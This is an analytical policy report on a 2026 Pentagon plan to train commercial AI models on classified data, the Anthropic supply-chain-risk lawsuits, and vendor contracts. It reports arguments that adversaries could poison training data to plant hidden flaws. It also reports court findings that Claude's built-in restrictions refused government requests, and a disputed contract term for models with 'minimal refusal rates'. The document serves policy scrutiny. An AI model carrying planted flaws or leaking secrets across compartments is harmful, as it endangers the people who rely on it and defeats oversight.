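Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means making a model behave as people intend, so the line could mean that he was willing to use models that sometimes misbehave. But in an office, "alignment" often means agreement among departments, and when Hegseth repeated the line in Texas, he had just complained about "staffing and committee cycles". He may have meant only that the military should act before everyone has signed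 off. He did not define the word in either place, but both readings support starting to train before every doubt is settled.

Several orders put the principle into practice. The CDAO must get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and the Department must treat that speed as a primary criterion when it buys models. Hegseth also told staff to remove "blockers" in processes including testing, certification and security approvals.

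New contracts for AI services must contain an "any lawful use" clause, which stops a supplier from forbidding military uses that the law allows. Anthropic refused such terms. The clause would remove one obstacle to a military model, since a company could not object to analysts using it to choose targets. But it would not necessarily give the Department permission to train, because a contract can allow every lawful use of a finished model and still let only the company change its weights.

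There is good evidence that the Department is slow. Hegseth announced in January that Grok would reach GenAI.mil, the portal for unclassified work, later that month, but Vincent reports that it arrived seven months late, on 31 August. One official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems.

However, the official's explanation for that gap does not support the case for training. On GenAI.mil, the official could not connect other software to the models, build agents or use a model inside an email inbox. Training on classified data would not fix these problems. Use of the Department's AI tools has also grown quickly without such training. Michael told the Senate in May that 1.4 million people had used them, up from 80,000 before GenAI.mil.

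Training each new model on classified data would add a delay, so the argument from speed supports giving users the newest models more clearly than training those models on secrets. It supports the March plan only if the training improves the models enough to justify the wait.

By October the Department was applying the argument to classification itself. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memo that blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" that endangered the mission. The memo started a pilot that will use AI to help manage classification and the handling of sensitive information. If the pilot produces more reliable labels, it could help staff sort files by level and compartment before a training run, though that is not its stated purpose.

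### From access to training

Hegseth did not mention training language models on secrets in the unclassified text of the January memorandum. He referred to changing how models behave only once, when he complained about ideological "tuning", which he wanted to keep out of the Department's models. He ordered staff to open data for "AI exploitation", but a model can exploit a secret report in that sense by looking it up and reading it, without being trained on it.

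Still, the orders provide much of what a training program would need. The CDAO can obtain the data, and the Department is to help write technical standards for new secure data centers and spend heavily on computing. Hegseth also wrote that the data advantage is "meaningless if our developers and operators cannot exploit it", and developers are the people who would train a model. But the orders contain neither a decision to put the data into a model's weights nor an argument that having a model read the files is not enough. The official made that argument in March, in one general claim about accuracy.

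The memorandum also has a classified annex with further initiatives that Hegseth wanted staff to speed up, and training could be one of them. The plan is compatible with his public strategy, but a reader in January could not have deduced from the public text that companies would train on classified data.

### The companion memorandum on Advana

Hegseth's strategy was one of three memoranda issued that day. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, treats them as a single program. In another of the three, the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg reorganized Advana, the platform where the Department combines and analyzes data from its many separate systems. He split Advana's staff into three teams. One handles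 financial management, another moves existing applications to the new system, and the third builds the War Data Platform, which is meant to give AI agents and other software a standard way to reach data across the Department.

A single route to the data would save work for anyone assembling a training set. But Feinberg did not mention training models, and much of his order is about accounting. The Department wants a clean audit of its working capital fund for fiscal 2027 and of all its accounts for fiscal 2028. Feinberg therefore told staff to prioritize financial, purchasing, logistics and readiness data, so the first data available for training would cover the Department's own operations more than foreign forces.

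The platform's stated purpose has not changed since. The CDAO's *Elizabeth Chirico*, an official biography of the program's director, also describes standardized and secure data access for AI agents and other applications. Those applications could work entirely by looking up the data.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI for all the national security agencies. Its aims, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), are faster adoption and better protection against foreign theft and manipulation. The full text, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), contains nothing about training models on classified data and uses the word "trained" only about people.

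Four of its provisions come close to the March plan:

- **Customized models.** Agencies should adapt commercial or open-source AI. Where a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons, they may use AI that a company or the government has customized. A version of Grok trained on secret reports would fit this description, so the President has left room for the plan without ordering it.
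- **Secure computing.** Officials had 90 days to draw up a roadmap that should include AI computing facilities with high security. The stated purpose is to support advanced systems "operating at scale", which could mean only running finished models.
- **Exchanges.** Within 120 days, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy were to start sharing data and models across separate secure networks. A model trained on secrets could then reach people far from the office that supplied the files.
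- **A classified annex.** It was due by 3 September and may deal with training.

In his June memorandum, Trump was more cautious about testing than Hegseth had been in January. He required AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to write standard methods for testing it. His definition of responding to an AI incident includes data "spillage", the usual term for classified information turning up where it should not be. Anyone training a model on secrets would have to meet these requirements too, so the memorandum weakens the argument that speed should decide whether to allow such training.

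### Which premises can be tested

The claim that commercial models have much to learn from secret files would be cheap to check, because the check involves no training. Staff in an accredited facility could run an ordinary model over a sample of reports and measure how well it predicts each token. The usual measure is the average surprise per token, in bits:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens; W)

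N is the number of tokens in the sample, and W again stands for the model's weights. As an invented example, suppose the model scores 2 bits on published military manuals and 4 bits on secret reports. It typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 4 in the manuals but only 1 in 16 in the reports. A large gap would suggest that the reports contain vocabulary and patterns the model lacks, though part of it would come from names and coordinates that training can't make predictable.

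The Department could also test how useful its old data is. Staff could, for example, train a model on reports up to 2023 and ask it about events in 2024 and 2025 whose outcomes the agencies now know. If data from Iraq and Afghanistan didn't improve answers to questions about China, the two decades of operations would be less valuable for training than Hegseth suggested. A fair test of overall accuracy would compare the trained model with the same model given good search tools instead of the extra training, since the Department already has the latter.

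Part of the premise about speed can be checked. Anyone with the records can count the days between a model's public release and its arrival on a military network, and government evaluators already estimate the gap between American and Chinese models. Michael said in May that the latest estimate from the Commerce Department's standards institute showed the American lead growing by a few months.

The claim that slowness is the greater danger is harder to test, because it depends on events that have not happened and on how much weight people give them. Hegseth's comparison was also about military AI as a whole, and the military already has commercial models that read classified files. If it waited another six months to train one, it would lose only what training would have added in that time. Officials would have to weigh that loss against the extra chance of a leak or a bad answer in a crisis,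 and Hegseth gave no estimate of either.

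## The case for strict limits and the case against

Some people who doubt the Department's case would still let companies train models on classified data, as long as the Department separates the models by clearance level and tests each one. Others would not give commercial language models this role at all. Most people in both groups were discussing military AI in general, so it isn't always clear how far their objections apply to the plan reported in March.

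### Train the models, but divide them

The main public comment on the plan itself came from Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. He told MIT Technology Review that there is little risk of secrets leaking to the outside world if the government sets the system up properly. He sees the serious risk inside the Department, where a shared model could, for example, give an operative's name to an office with no right to know it.

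The first half of that judgment fits what is known of the plan, since training would change only the copy of the model inside the accredited data center. To get a secret out, someone would have to steal that copy's weights or carry its answers out of the building.

Mehta did not publish a design, but his diagnosis points to one. Each model should learn only from files that all of its users may already open:

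D ⊆ A(u₁) ∩ A(u₂) ∩ … ∩ A(uₙ)

A strict access rule would let a person use a model only if they may open every file used to train it. Even if the model repeated a file word for word, the user could already have read the original. But the model might still combine permitted files into a conclusion that should be classified at a higher level than any of them.

The rule limits how much data a model can train on. Suppose three analysts may each open 100,000 files but have only 20,000 in common. A model for all three could train only on those 20,000, while a model for one of them could train on all 100,000. Adding users can shrink the shared set but never enlarge it. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst who is also at CSIS, described the general problem to German as a "Catch-22": a model that has learned enough to be useful has learned too much, and one that has learned less can't do its job.

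Brian Raymond, the former CIA analyst who runs Unstructured, said that "compartmentalization goes out the window" if every analyst's assistant can draw on all of an agency's secrets. His company prepares files for retrieval systems, so he would gain if agencies decided against training, but his point still follows from how training works.

The Department has not answered this objection publicly. In March, the official said that the Department would own the data and that company employees would rarely see it, but these assurances concern leaks to outsiders. Giving each group a separate model would also work against Hegseth's January orders, which sought to free data "stranded" in separate databases, because it would restore some of the barriers to sharing that data.

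### Who would do the testing

Congress's defense act for fiscal 2026 already calls for standards for testing publicly available models, such as ChatGPT, that agencies host in classified environments. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the standards must cover nine qualities, including performance, safety and lawfulness, and are meant for common uses such as machine translation and recognizing objects in images. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, add that the act requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon now uses, and a committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI.

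The nine qualities do not include a model's tendency to leak one user's secrets to another. An agency could treat such leaks as a safety issue, but the provision concerns hosting a public model, which contains no secrets when it arrives.

In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties institute at New York University, Toh and Ayoub (2026) say that Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees testing of major weapons and ended its contractor support. The office was responsible for 268 systems. It might never have reviewed a model for intelligence analysts, so the cuts are better evidence of the Department's priorities than of how it would test such a model.

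The Department can cite ChatGPT Mil as evidence of some patience. Defense One's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* reports that the Department approved it for unclassified work after months of security testing. But the testers looked mainly for ways to break in or ways for the model to escape. Testing for leaks between offices requires people who know the secrets well enough to recognize one in an answer, and few people hold enough clearances to do that across many compartments.

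### Keep commercial models out

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) made the fullest argument against using commercial models in military intelligence and targeting. They wrote it 17 months before the March report but already had in mind companies that fine-tune commercial models on military data. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies.

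Their main argument concerns traceability, a record of every part of a system and everyone who worked on it:

1. Military and safety-critical systems need such a record, so that inspectors can establish that nobody tampered with them.
2. Commercial models have none. They learn from vast amounts of web text of uncertain origin, and people whom the military never vetted prepare the data and score the answers.
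3. An adversary could therefore plant false material in the data, or give dishonest scores, and cause the model to fail in chosen circumstances.
4. Users can get around fine-tuning and safeguards that a developer adds later, so these do not make the model secure.

Unlike Mehta's objection, this one concerns the training a model receives before it reaches the accredited data center, which protects only the classified training. If the original model had a hidden flaw, dividing the files by clearance would not help, because every copy trained on those files would inherit it.

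Two of their other arguments apply less well to this plan. Khlaaf and colleagues warn that attackers can extract training data from a model's answers without access to its weights. On a closed network only approved users can query the model, so the attacker would have to be an insider or someone using an insider's account, which is the danger Mehta described. They also say that neural networks can't solve tasks outside their training data. That is a reason to distrust a commercial model with military work, but also a reason to train it on military data, and they note that companies fine-tune models for that purpose.

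The evidence on reliability has a similar weakness, since it comes from image systems rather than language models and is old for this field. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 news report that Project Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent in snow, compared with 84 percent for soldiers. In a 2021 Air Force test, another system detected missile threats 25 percent of the time because the footage was shot from a different angle than its training footage. The Air Force failure could help the Department's case, since the obvious fix is to train on data that matches the real task. These results do support testing models in realistic conditions before anyone depends on them.

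As an alternative, Khlaaf and colleagues suggest studying whether governments could build models solely for military use, without basing them on commercial models. They concede that such models would still make errors and that attackers could still extract data from them. Toh and Ayoub ask Congress to create a commission on the same question, with members from civil society, but do not ask for a ban.

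Supporters of commercial models answer that a military model built from scratch would perform worse. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) praises the June presidential memorandum for promising national security staff the most capable models "without delay", and those models are commercial. A model built from scratch would need far more computing than a fine-tuned one and could be out of date by the time it was ready. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, because its maker might not have kept up with the best (reported by Vincent). The same concern would apply to a single model built by the government.

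Chandler, the nuclear weapons laboratories' own model, does not meet the demand for traceability either, because it is based on Llama 3, whose training data the government did not choose.

### Companies as judges of their own products

Khlaaf also questions who decides whether a model is safe enough. In remarks to DefenseScoop, republished by the AI Now Institute, she said of the July 2025 contracts that defense systems have always required an independent assessment of a company's claims, and that proper testing takes much longer than the awards seemed to allow. She cited Grok, which had praised Hitler after xAI changed its standing instructions, and argued that a company that can steer a model like that has too much control over the military systems that use it.

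The Intercept found that the contracts called for the four companies to forecast the risks of their own future models. Khlaaf also objected to this, calling it a conflict of interest. She said the forecasts so far offered little evidence and focused on dangers that suit the companies, such as an arms race. According to the contracts, the Department wants the forecasts because the companies are good at making them and can help it avoid surprises. That is a sensible reason to ask the companies, but it does not explain who would check their answers.

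Toh and Ayoub found that the problem is older than language models. In 2022, the Pentagon's own unit for working with technology companies reported that the Department was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". Later the Department had Scale AI, which sells it language models, develop a framework for testing them. Michael puts much of the duty on the companies. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reported him saying so in June. Khlaaf could accept that companies have this duty and still want someone else to verify that they have met it.

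Khlaaf told The Intercept in September that decisions about targeting and about limits on a state's use of AI are "ultimately state obligations" and that companies should not be making them. The Department reasoned in much the same way when it refused Anthropic's limits. But they disagree about what should replace the company's judgment. The Department relies on the law and its own reading of it, while Khlaaf wants independent assessors.

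Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that company engineers work "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She said this casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have secured. She was discussing the contracts of 2025 and 2026, not the training plan, but training would probably bring company staff closer to military work, because somebody has to open the files when a training run goes wrong.

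OpenAI sees its cleared engineers and safety researchers as a safeguard, and its spokesperson said that its tools refuse uses that cross the company's published red lines. The first point has some merit, because an engineer who has seen the training data is more likely to notice a misuse than an executive who has not. But that engineer may not be free to tell the executive.

Secrecy makes all of this harder to check. Toh and Ayoub use the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" to describe how the workings of an AI model are obscure, and so are the national security decisions it feeds into. Company trade secrets add a third box. Training on classified files could make this worse. The Department might not know everything in the company's original training data, and the company would see little of the Department's, so possibly nobody could inspect everything the model had learned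 from. The Brennan Center's report also warns that the 2024 rules on AI in national security did not make clear how limits on collecting Americans' data apply to training. Toh and Ayoub accept that some details must stay secret, but say the Department could publish unclassified summaries of what it uses and how it tested it.

### Reactions in Congress and at the companies

German wrote that the March report "sparked immediate criticism", but no member of Congress appears to have made a detailed public statement on the plan. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, came closest in a letter to Hegseth two days before the story appeared. Warren (2026) asked what would stop Grok from leaking classified information once it ran on secret systems, and whether the Department had put it through the usual testing. She cited press reports that the NSA had found security concerns particular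 to Grok and that government testing had found it more vulnerable to data poisoning than other models. Both questions would become more pressing if xAI trained a model on secrets. Her example of the hundreds of thousands of private Grok chats that turned up on Google is less relevant, because those were records of conversations, not text that a model had memorized.

Eight days after the story, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and five other Democrats wrote to six companies, including OpenAI and xAI. The U.S. Senate's *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers* (2026) gives the text. The senators called rapid adoption of commercial AI a "legitimate objective" but faulted Hegseth's January strategy for not addressing governance. They asked whether the companies had trained or tested models for autonomous killing or bulk surveillance, and how engineers with security clearances could warn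 bosses without them about misuse. They did not ask whether any model would be trained on classified data. Unlike Khlaaf, they thought it reasonable for companies to build in their own controls until Congress writes binding rules.

In July, Warren complained that the Department had still told Congress nothing about its contracts except that they allow all lawful operational use. In her letter that month, she asked how the Department compares the accuracy of different companies' models, but again did not mention training. S. 4656, a Senate bill now before Congress, includes "training, fine-tuning" of AI models for the Department in its definition of covered contracts. That definition would cover the agreements that the March plan needs.

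Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that Google staff sent a letter in April urging their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* counted more than 580 signatures, over 20 of them from directors and vice presidents. The staff argued that Google can't monitor its models on networks cut off from the internet, so it would have to rely on the Department's assurances that they weren't being misused. Training on classified data would strengthen that argument, because Google would no longer know what its model had learned.

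A Google researcher told Fortune (2026) that about a thousand people had signed by early May. By then the Department had announced its agreement with Google. Staff protests led Google to leave Project Maven in 2018, but Fortune reported that the company has since shut down many of the internal mailing lists employees used to organize.

### Five disputed questions

The Department, those who would divide and test the models, and those who would keep commercial models out disagree on five questions:

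1. How much does training add to letting a model look documents up? The official in March expected better accuracy on certain tasks. If the gain is small, even a well-divided model may not be worth the trouble.
2. Would a trained model reveal secrets to the wrong users? Mehta thinks this is the serious danger, and Khlaaf and colleagues think that a determined questioner can get training data out of any current model. The Department has not said.
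3. Can the Department wall secrets off inside a model, or remove them later? Mehta's approach needs a workable way to do the former. Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that removal works.
4. Would the model behave as intended? Hegseth would accept some imperfection for the sake of speed. People who favor testing think that tests can find the worst faults in time, while Khlaaf and colleagues fear faults that were in the commercial model before it reached the Department.
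5. Who would control the model and the data in it? The Department wants no company to limit its lawful uses, the senators want companies to keep some controls for now, and Khlaaf wants independent assessors to judge the risks.

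## What the AI companies have agreed to and refused

The Department can train a company's model on classified data only if the company agrees or has released the weights for anyone to use. The companies' contracts are therefore the best public evidence of what they have accepted. Anthropic, one of the four main candidates, was suing the Department by the time of the March report.

### The prototype agreements of 2025

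OpenAI reached the first agreement in June 2025, when it won a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for office work and for combat, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). On 14 July, the CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each also worth up to $200 million.

The $200 million announced for OpenAI's agreement is a ceiling, the most the Department may spend. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists the agreement's potential value as $1,999,999, about 1 percent of that. The listing may leave out later amendments, so it doesn't show what OpenAI has received, but $200 million is probably a poor guide to the size of the early work.

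Anthropic was already well established in classified work. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history, most of which neither side disputes. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Department had used Claude Gov since March 2025, three months before Anthropic announced it. After 18 months of vetting, the Department's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. Companies would also need a facility clearance to train models on classified data, so Anthropic would have been a strong candidate.

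### The two uses Anthropic refused

In the fall of 2025, the Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the portal for unclassified work. The Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on use and accept "all lawful uses", and in January Hegseth extended that demand to every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions. Its terms for the military already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic kept two bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

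Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the bans in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, between December and early March. On surveillance, Anthropic believed existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, it believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task where a mistake could be so grave. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department switch to another supplier if it needed terms Anthropic couldn't accept.

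Both objections were about how people use a finished model. The judge's account of the talks contains nothing about training on classified data, so Anthropic's refusal is not evidence that it would have either rejected or joined the March plan.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, formally finding that its product endangers national security. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires.

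Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. He issued his formal determination on 3 March. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Department's chief information officer ordered staff on 6 March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

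### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI published some of the terms the next day and added to them on 2 March. The terms let the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes", a condition Anthropic had refused.

The company also announced three red lines. Two of them closely match Anthropic's bans, and the third covers automated decisions with serious consequences, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The contract language that OpenAI published is narrower than the red lines:

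| Red line | Contract language, in summary | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans at home, including with personal data bought from companies | Information about Americans that an agency gathers unintentionally |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent control of such weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control | Cases where none of these requires it |
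| No high-stakes automated decisions | No such decisions where the same rules require a person's approval | Cases where none of them requires it |

Much therefore depends on the government's own rules. The contract cites the Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban the weapons. OpenAI says the contract fixes the laws and policies on weapons and surveillance as they stand today, so the Department could not loosen the limits by rewriting a policy. The published extracts give a date only for the 2023 directive. They refer to the other rules as "applicable" law or directives, which a court might read as whatever applies at the time.

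OpenAI relies more on technology than on contract wording. It runs the model in the cloud behind its own filters and will not install it on edge devices, such as a drone's computer, where the model might guide a weapon without a connection. OpenAI also says it is not giving the Department models without safety training.

Anthropic's terms were firmer, but it had almost no means of enforcing them. The judge found that its two bans were purely contractual and that the company could not see how the Department used Claude. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that scored users' requests for risk, but the tool could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

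OpenAI says it asked the Department to offer the same terms to every AI company and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. Some employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

### The wider field in May

Google and xAI soon reached their own agreements for classified networks. The 1 May announcement brought the number of companies to eight. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, names Nvidia, Reflection, Amazon Web Services and Oracle alongside OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI's owner, SpaceX.

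Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent out large-scale computing, which a training program would need as well as a model. Nvidia makes AI chips and also releases models that anyone can download. Reflection is a start-up that set out to build powerful downloadable models. With such a model, the Department could run the training itself, as the nuclear weapons laboratories did with Llama 3, and no company would have to see the data or approve each use. Nothing in the letter suggests that the Department chose Nvidia or Reflection for this reason.

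### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, which have to be challenged in different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. The two courts ruled differently, which is why some news reports say a court overturned the designation and others say a court upheld it.

| | Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the law | A defense procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
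| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation during the case | 8 April: refused to suspend it |
| Judgment | 27 August: set the designation aside | 25 September: upheld it, 2–1 |
| Latest known position | Judgment still in effect on 25 September | Petition for rehearing filed on 13 October, undecided on 20 November |

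Anthropic (2026) stressed in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that the two designations rest on separate legal authority. The difference in wording may matter because § 3252 concerns what "an adversary" might do to a military system, while § 4713 covers "any person", which makes § 4713 easier to apply to an American supplier.

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the San Francisco case, called the government's record "slim". All the government's reasons were in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The main reason was that Anthropic might access Claude through a backdoor after the Department installed it. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely dropped that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

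The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic to protect its models, because the company had become increasingly hostile in the press and had criticized the Department's views on AI. Lin ruled that the designation punished Anthropic for its speech and violated the First Amendment. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting, and that the designation was arbitrary and did not meet the requirements of § 3252.

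Lin based her finding partly on how the government had behaved. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Immediately after it, the Department kept negotiating and told the company they were "very close". By August, the government was discussing the use of Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work. She concluded that officials who really feared sabotage would not have done these things.

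Her ruling did not require the Department to buy Claude, and she noted that nobody disputed the Department's freedom to choose its suppliers. Anthropic lost some of its claims, including one that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The D.C. Circuit viewed the same events differently, as it had signaled in April when it refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary, quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against court interference with military AI during a war. In an onstage interview in September, Michael called this the more important case and the court "more of a national security-oriented forum".

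Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The two judges gave three facts as support for the Department's decision:

- Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks.
- On more than one occasion, those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
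- The Department and Anthropic had recently disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation then under way overseas.

The majority reasoned that the Department could not be sure Claude would work when needed. One of the refusals probably occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, since the government's lawyers repeatedly cited an incident there in the California case. Lin found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem, and that nothing suggested malice. A Pentagon lawyer could reply that a refusal during a war would cause harm before anyone could fix the problem.

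The majority also had to decide whether these facts fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Section 4713 defines it as the danger that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Anthropic argued that this describes hostile acts by spies and foreign states. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority as answering that to manipulate can simply mean to control something skillfully, and to deny can mean to decline to allow it. On this reading, the question is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

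Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point, concluding that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert a product. She wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not that kind of risk (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that the majority's reading would apply to any contractor willing to enforce limits that the Department considers unreasonable.

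The text partly supports both readings. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But the list begins with sabotage, and judges often interpret a general phrase such as "otherwise manipulate" in light of the specific words before it. Henderson's reading seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by a supply chain attack, while the majority's fits a buyer's practical concern, since a weapons system that stops working is useless whatever the cause.

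The courts also reached opposite conclusions on the Constitution. The majority held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential, and that this did not penalize speech. It also ruled that notice after the exclusion was enough, because the Department notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the decision. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March but did not receive the underlying determination until 19 March.

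In practice, the Department can exclude Claude from its own systems and from work that contractors do for it. Lin struck down Hegseth's wider ban, which had barred contractors from all other business with Anthropic.

The majority's reasoning could apply to companies other than Anthropic. OpenAI also trains restrictions into its models and promises they will refuse certain uses. If motive does not matter, those refusals could in principle count as a supply chain risk too. The Department is unlikely to say so while OpenAI accepts its contract terms, but a company that trained a military model would know that the Department might use the supply chain risk designation in a later dispute over the model's behavior.

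On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic also warns more broadly that American companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

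On 20 November, while the petition was still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favor of the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could rehear the case and still reach the same result.

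### The move off Claude

The Department kept removing Claude while both cases continued. In March, Central Command was still using Claude to help identify targets in Iran despite Hegseth's ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. A week after Lin's judgment, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, took recent remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as a sign that the administration was not fully united on Anthropic.

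On 10 September, eight days after the 180-day limit, about a tenth of the classified work still used Anthropic's models, and Michael expected to finish moving it that month. By 5 October, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to iNews24, a Korean news site citing the BBC. The move had run past its original target because so many systems used Claude.

The removal therefore took about seven months from the order of 6 March, even though, as far as the public record shows, Claude had only read classified files and had not been trained on them. If the Department had a similar dispute with the maker of a model trained on such files, it would also have to repeat the training with another model.

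Michael told reporters, according to Vincent, that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind its rivals. This is a good argument for adding OpenAI, Google and xAI, but not for removing Anthropic, which leaves the Department with one fewer leading supplier. To justify the removal, the Department needs its other argument, that a supplier who restricts lawful uses is unreliable.

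Having several suppliers could also weaken the Department's position, because a company that expects the Department to switch models every few months has less reason to lend its best engineers to a long training project. But no single company could hold up the whole program by refusing a term, and the Department seems to care most about preventing that after its experience with Anthropic.

### "Mission Models" and the disputed phrase

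The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. The closest they come to the military versions in the March report is OpenAI's task of testing and refining "Mission Models". The third version of the contract, labeled P00003, defines these as OpenAI models "designed for national security use cases" that have "minimal refusal rates".

A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The document does not give a figure for "minimal" or describe the requests. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI safety researcher, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant few safeguards or none. It could also mean removing pointless refusals, such as those officers had met when they asked ordinary models about war planning. The two are hard to separate in a contract, because a model that declines fewer harmless requests may also decline fewer dangerous ones.

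OpenAI denies having agreed to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document looked like an early draft from the Department, that OpenAI had rejected the language and that the Department had removed it. The government's account changed several times:

1. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract.
2. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that.
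3. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Michael, suggested it might be a draft but said he was unsure what it was. He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying.
4. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version.
5. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

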